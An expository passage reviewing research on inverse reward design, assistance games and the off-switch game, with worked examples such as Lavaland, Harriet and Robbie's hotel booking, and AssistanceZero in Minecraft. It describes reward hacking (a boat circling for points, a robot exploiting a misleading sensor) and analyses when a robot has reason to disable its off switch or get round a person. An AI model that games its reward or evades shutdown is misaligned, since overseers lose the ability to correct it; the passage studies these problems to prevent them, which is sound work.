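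The reference point works as a default, which the robot abandons only for an option that is better under every hypothesis. If the reference point is the safe route, that route scores 0 under every hypothesis and the lava route scores −8, 2 and 12. The lava route's worst score is below 0, so the robot goes around. If the reference point is the lava route, the safe route scores 8, −2 and −12, so the robot crosses the lava.

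Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first was the starting position, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second was the feature totals from the training world, which makes the robot try to reproduce what it would have experienced there. The third adjusts for how much reward is available overall under each hypothesis. The training totals worked best, probably because the test maps still usually had a route similar to those in training. The researchers expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

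### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared robots that used inverse reward design with a robot that maximised the proxy as written, and measured the share of runs in which each entered a lava cell.

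The first two conditions were simple. In the side-effect condition, the robot had a feature for each kind of terrain, including lava, but the proxy's weight on lava was arbitrary because any value would have produced the same behaviour in training. The literal robot would drive through lava if it was in the way. A robot using inverse reward design therefore treated that weight as uninformative.

The other simple condition tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors, which always agreed about the terrain during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to the first sensor and like grass to the second, and the proxy relied on the first. Amodei and Clark had described a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where the score usually rose as a boat got closer to winning, but the machine learned to collect points by going round in circles. In Lavaland, a reward function that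 used the second sensor would have fitted the training world equally well, so planning for the worst case led the robot to a target that both sensors recognised.

In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and had forgotten that lava might exist. The researchers turned these values into a proxy in two ways. In the first, they fitted a linear formula directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the second, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then applied Alice's values to the labels.

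Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both simple conditions, and the results with raw numbers were similar. Many linear formulas give matching values for dirt, grass and the target but different values for the unfamiliar numbers that lava produces, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava.

All the robots did much worse with the classifier. It could label lava only as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell as the target, and the literal robot would then head straight for that cell. For inverse reward design, the difficulty was in the inference. The robot planned its behaviour using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers, but then had to find a linear reward function on the raw numbers that matched this behaviour, and work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding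 a matching function was much easier when the proxy was also defined on the raw numbers.

These experiments show that the idea works when its assumptions hold, but they are an easy test in some ways. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score for avoiding lava. The researchers chose the planning method by comparing results in the two simple conditions, so its success there is partly due to that choice. They also chose the proxies themselves, so the experiments provide no evidence about the mistakes real designers make.

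### Asking the designer

A robot that avoids whatever it has not seen before also avoids good things. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it would walk past a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it walks around lava. They expect the robot will have to ask its designer about rewards it is unsure of.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how a system could ask its designer about the objective she intends. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. At first she tells the assistant only to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks a $7 nonstop flight, which is the best available. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights,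 so the assistant buys one she doesn't want the next time it shops.

Ordinary inverse reward design can't help much here, because Alice's final reward function shows only that the $7 flight was the best of those on offer. So the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would make the assistant buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither but prefers the second, so the assistant infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

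A question like this reveals how a person ranks options other than her favourite. With four possible reward functions, a perfectly rational designer who is asked for the best one can give only four different answers. By asking her to compare two at a time, the machine could eventually learn which of the 24 possible rankings is hers. The machine picks each question to minimise its expected uncertainty about the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues also designed questions in which the person adjusts the weights of one or a few features, for example by moving sliders, while the others stay fixed.

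The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects for the robot to approach or avoid. In each test, the machine asked 20 questions about one training environment. The researchers then measured its regret, the true reward it lost by not behaving optimally, in 100 new environments. Questions that offered the full set of reward functions taught the machine more at first, but small sets did better after as few as five questions, even when the machine picked the sets at random. Picking them for their informativeness worked better still.

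However, the people in these tests were simulated. Their answers came from the same formula, with the same β, that the machine used to interpret them, so the tests could not show what happens when real people answer differently. The machine also still can't learn how much lava matters if the training environment has no lava, because changing the lava weight in any reward function it could ask about would not change the resulting behaviour.

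### Choosing better environments

To learn about lava, the robot has to show the designer an environment with lava in it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), after the designer writes each reward function, the robot searches a large collection of possible environments for the one that would teach it most about the true reward, and asks her to write a reward function that works there too. If she sees that a feature is missing, she can add it, and the robot reinterprets all her earlier reward functions with the new feature included.

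They tried it on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The car's reward function had six features, including speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, the robot's choice of environments led to lower regret than choosing at random or picking the most crowded roads. One of the robot's more useful suggestions was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy, but the car crashed on it.

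Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards for the same task. He and Dragan checked the resulting driving for seven kinds of problems, such as collisions and leaving the road, and found the fewest problems when the robot had chosen the environments. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, so they may be better at this than most designers. The robot also can't suggest an environment outside the collection it searches, such as one with lava if none in the collection has it.

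### One environment at a time

Designers normally look for one reward function that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward function for each. The robot treats every one as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies their likelihoods:

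P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

It then plans using the average of the posterior. The method is meant to make rewards easier to write, whereas the Lavaland robots used their uncertainty to act cautiously.

This time real people designed the rewards, by moving sliders. Thirty worked on five grid worlds, and sixty on a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a table, a vase, and a person's head and torso. Everyone tried designing rewards both separately and jointly. On average, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time than joint design, and people rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. It also produced rewards with 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments.

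Ratner and colleagues ran further studies to find out when designing rewards separately stops being better than designing them jointly. They used grid worlds with five relevant kinds of terrain. Separate design was clearly better when each environment contained three or four kinds. The two methods did about equally well with two kinds, because the joint task was already simple, and with all five, because each separate task was as hard as the joint one. When the number of environments varied, separate design saved a significant amount of time only with five environments, and not with three, seven or nine, although regret remained lower. Across these studies, it reduced time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent, which was less than in the main experiments.

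The grid-world study also provides some evidence about how inverse reward design works on rewards that people wrote. The robot's regret fell when it treated a joint reward as evidence instead of taking it literally, though not as far as with separate rewards. But Ratner and colleagues had shown participants the desired route and asked them to reproduce it. Participants didn't have to decide what mattered, so they couldn't make the mistake that inverse reward design is mainly meant to handle, which is forgetting something that matters.

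### Missing hypotheses and repeated mistakes

Even a robot that asks good questions can learn the true reward only if its hypotheses include something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would capture what Alice wants.

Mindermann and colleagues provide a partial answer. Their simulated designer had a true reward that depended on combinations of features, but they asked it only about simple weighted sums. A machine whose hypotheses included such combinations still learned the reward well, because the likelihood depends on the behaviour that a proxy produces, and so the proxies don't need the same form as the true reward. A machine that wrongly assumed the true reward was a weighted sum became confident and did badly in new environments. Worst-case planning would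 not have protected it, since that helps only if the machine still treats the worst case as possible.

Another difficulty is that the likelihood formula treats designers' mistakes as random and independent, when people often repeat the same mistake. If Alice never thinks about noise, she will leave it out of the reward for all five of her environments. If those environments gave her reason to mention noise, a robot that multiplies the likelihoods will count the same oversight five times and conclude that noise doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors, and studies of how real designers err, to future work.

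*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) addresses part of this problem. If a robot learns conflicting reward functions from two sources, at least one of the models it used to interpret the sources must be wrong, so multiplying the likelihoods could give a confident answer that neither source supports. The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead considers a broader range of possible rewards. It balanced caution and informativeness well in a toy environment. But it depends on the sources disagreeing, so if both leave out noise, the robot has no conflict to notice.

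A robot that interprets its instructions may also be harder to predict than one that follows them literally. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Hadfield-Menell that he finds his text editor, which does exactly what he types, much easier to predict than Google, which guesses what he meant. Hadfield-Menell replied that a text editor can do far fewer things, and that in the complicated settings where people use AI, predictable often means "predictably bad". That is a fair reply when the alternative is a robot that reliably drives into lava, but it is less convincing when the designer has tested her reward function thoroughly and the robot's model of her is less reliable than that function.

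### Language models and machine-written rewards

Researchers have applied very little of this to language models. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to infer a language model's true objective from a written reward function and the setting it was written for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, which tests such agents in simple grid worlds, cites the 2017 paper, but most recent research deals with related problems.

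Some research concerns reward functions written by language models. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) describes a system that estimates how uncertain a language model is about the parts of a reward function it proposes, which makes the search for a good one more efficient. *RHyVE* (2026) treats rewards written by language models as hypotheses to verify. Both approaches allow for the possibility that a written reward is wrong. Inverse reward design would go further by inferring what the person wanted from the reward the language model wrote and the environment it wrote it for. This would require a new model of the designer, because a language model's mistakes may be quite different from Alice's.

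*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much true reward is lost when developers train a language model on an imperfect reward model, and explains why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. Combining them resembles planning with a sample of possible rewards, but the reward models come from people's comparisons of responses, and nobody asks where a written objective came from.

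*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts, like inverse reward design, from a true reward too complicated to write down and a proxy that approximates it. But its model assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. In Lavaland, by contrast, the robot learned to distrust its lava weight only because it knew what the training world had contained.

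Applying the original method to a language model would also take an enormous amount of computing. Calculating the likelihood requires working out how the machine would have behaved under each reward function the designer could have written. In a small grid, planning is enough. For a language model, the direct way would be a separate training run for each one. He and Dragan already considered this impractical for robots that learn by reinforcement, and left open how to do it efficiently.

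## When the person knows that the machine is learning

Alice wrote her reward function for a robot that would take it literally. If she had known the robot would treat it as evidence of what she wanted, she might have written a different one. People often behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. A father ties his shoelaces in two seconds, but when his daughter is watching to learn how, he goes slowly and holds up each loop. A machine that didn't account for his teaching might infer that he likes tying them slowly.

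### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's behaviour as if she didn't know the robot was watching.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer her reward function and then pursue it. The first is that a robot that watches her make coffee might learn to seek coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix this by making the robot's objective to maximise her reward. The second flaw is harder to fix, because the most efficient way to make coffee is a poor way to teach the robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do about a pot left on the hotplate, even though neither helps her make today's cup faster.

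They therefore proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and the robot are two players in one game. Researchers now use "assistance game" for the wider family of such models, which includes the off-switch game. The game has a world model in which both players act, a set of possible true rewards, and a prior over them that both players know. At the start, chance picks the true reward θ (theta) from the prior. The person sees it and the robot does not. At each step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward R(s, h, r; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action h and the robot's action r. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest

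expected value = E[Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

Neither player gets extra reward for teaching or learning. The person teaches when the better help she will get later is worth more than what she gives up now to teach, and the robot learns because doing so increases the reward they share. Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that in ordinary reward learning, a machine first infers the reward and then acts on it. In an assistance game it does both together, so it may be worthwhile for the machine to stop halfway through a job and ask a question.

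### Paperclips and staples

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates this with an example from the 2016 paper, in which a woman named Harriet and a robot named Robbie make paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. Robbie doesn't know θ and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

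If Harriet were alone, she would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 0.5 and two staples whenever it was below. She would make one of each only if she valued them exactly equally.

Suppose Robbie assumes that she is behaving this way. If she makes two paperclips, Robbie infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Making 90 paperclips is then worth 67.5 on average, while making 50 of each item is worth 50, so Robbie makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, if she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, Robbie infers that θ is 0.5. Making 90 of either item would then be worth only 45, so Robbie makes 50 of each.

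Harriet can work all this out, and so she knows what she will get in total:

| Harriet makes | Robbie then makes | Total value | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.1 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.9 |

Making two paperclips is best only if 92θ is more than 51, so θ must be above 51/92, or about 0.554. Making two staples is best only if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so θ must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those values, Harriet makes one of each. At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples loses her 0.02 on her own items but makes Robbie's output worth about 4 more to her.

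If Robbie takes into account that she is doing this, its inferences change but its actions don't. If she makes one of each, Robbie now infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, which still averages 0.5. If she makes two paperclips, it infers an average of about 0.78. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects the person to behave as an expert.

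Averaged over all values of θ, Harriet's total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, but that is almost as much as she would get if Robbie knew θ.

The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". If both players use this reversed code, they lose at most 2 points. But if Harriet cares only about staples and uses the reversed code while Robbie uses the natural one, she ends up with 92 worthless paperclips. Hadfield-Menell found a similar problem in his thesis, in a game where the person is still discovering which option is best. If she chose her actions purely as messages, the pair could learn as well as possible, but the result could be arbitrarily bad if the robot decoded them differently.

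### Teaching by demonstration

The 2016 paper also tested teaching in a larger simulated task. A person steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The robot learned with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. It then started from a random place and had to collect as much reward as it could by itself.

A simulated expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A simulated teacher instead worked out which features the robot would expect to see under the true reward, then chose a route that balanced matching those features against collecting reward. In the paper's example, the teacher visited both valuable areas. Over 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately than robots that learned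 from the expert.

Teaching worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate value of β, which measures how rational the person is. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the route. If it expected perfect behaviour, many rewards predicted the same route, so the teacher could not show the robot which was right.

However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, whereas a real person has to guess. The robot also has to infer whether the person is trying to teach it.

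### When the robot expects a lesson and doesn't get one

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot does more harm by wrongly assuming that a person is literal or by wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic. A literal person simply pursues her objective, while a pedagogic person chooses her actions to inform a literal robot, which is one that assumes she is literal. A pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching.

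In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden if it started with equal probabilities. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have used it if she could. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just going for a walk.

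Milli and Dragan proved that the four combinations always rank in the same order, from best to worst:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof has three steps. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because, with a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

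A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it therefore does at least as badly as one that fails to recognize teaching. But the second pair beats the fourth partly because the person in it is a better teacher, and a designer can choose only the robot. The ranking isn't enough to determine whether a pedagogic robot gains more with people who teach than it loses with people who don't, which the designer needs to know.

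Data from real people gave a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which sixty people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some people were paid only for their own score. Others also earned a bonus for the score of a learner who would watch them, and this second group tended to visit several safe colours and loop over the safe tiles. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, as the theory predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, it identified the true reward slightly less often than the literal robot, although the difference was not statistically significant.

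Part of the reason is that people varied. The teaching model fit better than the literal one for only 70 per cent of the people who had a reason to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explained only some of the gap, and giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan showed that this can happen because a model can get better at predicting actions whose meaning is already obvious but worse at predicting the ambiguous ones, which the robot's inference depends on.

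Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For the first shape, the only correct next move is to add a block at the side. For the second, adding one at the side or on top is equally good. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.25, and the person adds a block at the side. Even if the literal robot assumes she is perfectly rational, its posterior for the first shape is

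(1 × 0.25) / (1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4

So it builds the second shape. It would have done the same if she had put the block on top, so she has no way to get the shape she wants. The pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so it builds the first shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control even if its model of the person is inaccurate, because the robot responds more to what she does. This helps someone who understands how the robot will interpret her. But a literal person who wants the second shape will add her block at the side half the time, and then the pedagogic robot builds the wrong one.

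### Teaching a recommender system

People who use recommender systems are already trying to teach them. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty said they deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to influence what the app showed them. Nineteen ran searches for the same purpose, and fourteen clicked on posts to get more like them. Designers usually call such behaviour "implicit feedback", meaning evidence that users give unintentionally. Li and colleagues propose a separate category for behaviour that users intend as feedback.

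Some people preferred to swipe past a post rather than press "Not interested" because swiping was a weaker signal. One worried that if many people marked a post as uninteresting, it might not reach those who needed it. She deliberately left the button alone, so a system that treated her inaction as a weaker version of pressing it would have inferred her preferences fairly well.

Other messages are easier to misread. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment with a custom music player, followed by a survey. Nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in real life, and some said they ignored things they liked so that the system wouldn't flood them with more. A system that took this behaviour at face value would infer that they disliked those things.

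The interviews and the survey rely on what people say about their own habits, and most of Li and colleagues' interviewees were between 18 and 25. Cen's experiment tested behaviour directly by giving listeners different information about the algorithm and different incentives. The two studies are good evidence that many users try to teach the algorithm, but these attempts don't always work. One user who had moved on from a volleyball anime searched for a new anime, but the app kept showing her merchandise for the old one.

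### From a handful of goals to Minecraft

Solving an assistance game means planning over everything the robot might come to believe and everything that might happen in the world. In the 2016 paper's method, the number of joint actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible rewards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor and the assumption that the person is rational. In its solutions, the person still taught and the robot still treated her actions as teaching. Even so, games in earlier research had fewer than twenty possible goals.

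Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a small version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible plans. With the same simulated person, the assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for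 the best version of PPO.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people build. A model close to the noisily rational one finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. A model that only imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The most useful model combined imitation with planning and finished 44 per cent in the same time.

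Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with methods that resemble the training of language models. One assistant learned to predict what a builder would do next, and another then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. Each saved the simulated builder about five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game because single moves are difficult to judge.

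Finally, real people built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it removed the others.

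This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but it covers only the assistant's side of the game. The simulated person followed a fixed policy and didn't work out how best to teach. The real people could see the plan as a transparent blueprint, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

### Work since AssistanceZero

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied both halves. In their version, the person's preference can change from round to round, and the two players have to develop a common code as they play. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies to choose from. The researchers, who include Russell, gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for such repeated games. Over many rounds, the players' average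 reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same, and most experts believe they are different.

The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which real people won't do. It also covers the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in a particular game. For example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because a single well-chosen action reveals the goal.

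Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and a description of the user's task would be the hidden goal. A second language model that could see the description would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to make the user think it had succeeded when it hadn't.

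By contrast, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to write only text that a language model can predict with high confidence, such as routine code, and to leave design decisions to the person. This avoids misreading her goal, but it limits the assistant to text that almost anyone would have written next.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is closer to what Laidlaw and colleagues had in mind. It describes an assistance game for language-model agents in which the user's intent is a sentence in ordinary language, hidden from the agent, and the agent weighs what it could learn by asking for clarification. The agent's model of the user differs from the simulated user in the tests, so the agent has to cope with some misspecification, as it would with a real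 person.

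## Not pressing the off switch

If a machine tells a person what it is about to do and she could stop it but doesn't, her inaction is evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the simplest version of this situation, an assistance game in which each player makes one decision. A robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, and they wanted to know when a robot would have a reason to leave it working.

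### Three moves

The robot has a plan and moves first. It can switch itself off, announce the plan and wait, or carry out the plan at once by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the person. If it waits, the person either presses the off switch or lets the plan go ahead.

The plan is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. If the robot is off, the outcome is worth 0. Since the robot's objective is to maximise her reward, both players get the same score:

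| The robot | She presses | She doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| announces the plan and waits | 0 | U |
| acts at once | U | U |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the off switch if U is below 0 and otherwise does nothing. If the robot waits and she does nothing, it can infer that the plan is good for her, and it goes ahead. If she presses the switch, it can infer that the plan was bad for her, so stopping was better by the only standard the robot has. Either way, the robot loses nothing by waiting.

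### A hotel worth between −40 and +60

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives a numerical example in which Harriet's robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. Robbie considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely for the booking, so booking at once is worth 10 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

If Robbie proposes the hotel and waits, Harriet lets the booking go ahead if the hotel is good for her and presses the switch if it is bad. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is good, and a good booking is worth 30 on average. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the score is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

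Harriet's silence raises Robbie's estimate of the hotel's value from 10 to 30. Robbie gets the new estimate by applying Bayes' rule to her choice between two options. A rational Harriet stays silent if the hotel is worth more than 0 and presses the off switch if it is worth less. Her silence therefore rules out every value below 0 and leaves the values from 0 to 60 equally likely, with an average of 30. If she had pressed the switch, the values from −40 to 0 would have remained, with an average of −20.

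When Harriet doesn't press the off switch, Robbie learns only that the hotel's value to her is above zero. She would leave the switch alone whether the hotel was worth 1 or 59, so Robbie can't conclude that she is delighted with it.

Robbie also has a reason to ask about plans that it expects to be bad. If the hotel's value were between −60 and +40, the average would be −10, and Robbie would drop the idea if it couldn't ask Harriet. Proposing it to her is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because there is a 40% chance that she would like it, and its average value would then be +20.

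This reasoning fails if the switch is triggered at random. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of shutting Robbie down, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 he expects from booking at once. Harriet's use of the switch helps Robbie because it depends on what the hotel is worth to her, whereas lightning is equally likely to stop a good booking or a bad one.

### The value of information

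Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, meaning the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of its other two moves. Their Theorem 1 states that if the person is rational, then

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] } ≥ 0

The first quantity is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting at once. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. If the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is better than either acting at once or switching itself off.

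The theorem is closely related to a result that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If getting evidence uses no time or other resources, seeing it before deciding never lowers the expected value of the decision. For the same reason, the robot with the pile of papers did better on average by first seeing what its owner would do with them. Here the evidence is whether Harriet presses the off switch.

The incentive to wait gets smaller as the robot becomes more confident. If the hotel is worth between −10 and +90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Waiting is still better, but only by half a point. If Harriet values the time it takes to answer at more than half a point, Robbie should book without asking.

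*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions that feedback is free, that the players play only once, and that the person is rational. Minor changes to these assumptions can remove the robot's reason to defer, though some of the resulting behaviour may still be close enough to deference to prevent the worst outcomes.

A robot that is certain what its plan is worth gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, since a rational person would only do what the robot already expects. If she might make a mistake, the robot does worse by waiting than by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot defers when it is uncertain what the person wants and also expects her to choose well.

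### A toddler with an off switch

People make mistakes, so a robot sometimes shouldn't defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Offering the child an off switch would be reckless. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so.

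To model mistakes, they assume a noisily rational person, who lets a plan of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

Here β measures noise, the reverse of its meaning in the formula for choices that Jeon and colleagues use. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational, and as β grows her decision comes closer to a coin toss. In the hotel example, noise has this effect:

| β | Chance that Harriet allows a hotel worth −20 | Value of waiting | Best move |
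|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | wait |
| 10 | 0.12 | 16.5 | wait |
| 50 | 0.40 | 9.4 | book at once |
| infinite | 0.50 | 5 | book at once |

Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. She does this by pressing the switch when the robot expects the plan to be good, or by letting the plan go ahead when the robot expects it to be bad. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because her choice depends on how good the plan is. This term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by π′, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow a plan as the plan gets better.

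For a perfectly rational person, with μ = 10 and σ = 30, the terms are about 11.3 and 3.7, so Δ is about 7.6. This is close to the 8 in Russell's example, which uses a belief with a similar mean and spread. If a toddler presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and she stops half of all trips. With the same mean, Δ is −5, so the car should keep driving.

Bell curves and this particular pattern of noise are convenient assumptions, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that neither is necessary. The robot's best move depends on just five numbers, whatever its belief and however the person errs. They are the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probabilities that the person decides correctly in each case. The value of waiting is

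P(good) × P(she allows it | good) × (average value if good) + P(bad) × P(she allows it | bad) × (average value if bad)

For the hotel, this comes to 18 times the chance that Harriet allows a good booking, minus 8 times the chance that she allows a bad one. If she is equally accurate about both, Robbie should wait, provided she is right more than about 69 per cent of the time.

A robot has a reason to get round a person who presses the off switch too often, but not one who presses it too rarely. If Harriet never blocks a good booking, waiting for her is at least as good as booking at once, however many bad bookings she lets through, because Robbie would have made those anyway. But the silence of someone who rarely presses the switch is weak evidence that a plan is good.

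### Why the robot can't be as uncertain as possible

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might be tempted to make the robot as uncertain as possible. When the range of the hotel's possible values widens to between −90 and +110, the average stays at 10, but the gain from waiting rises from 8 to about 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a designer who programs a robot for a customer she hasn't met. The designer knows how much customers in general value the robot's plan, and the robot also gets a noisy observation of what this customer wants. The robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as this evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced.

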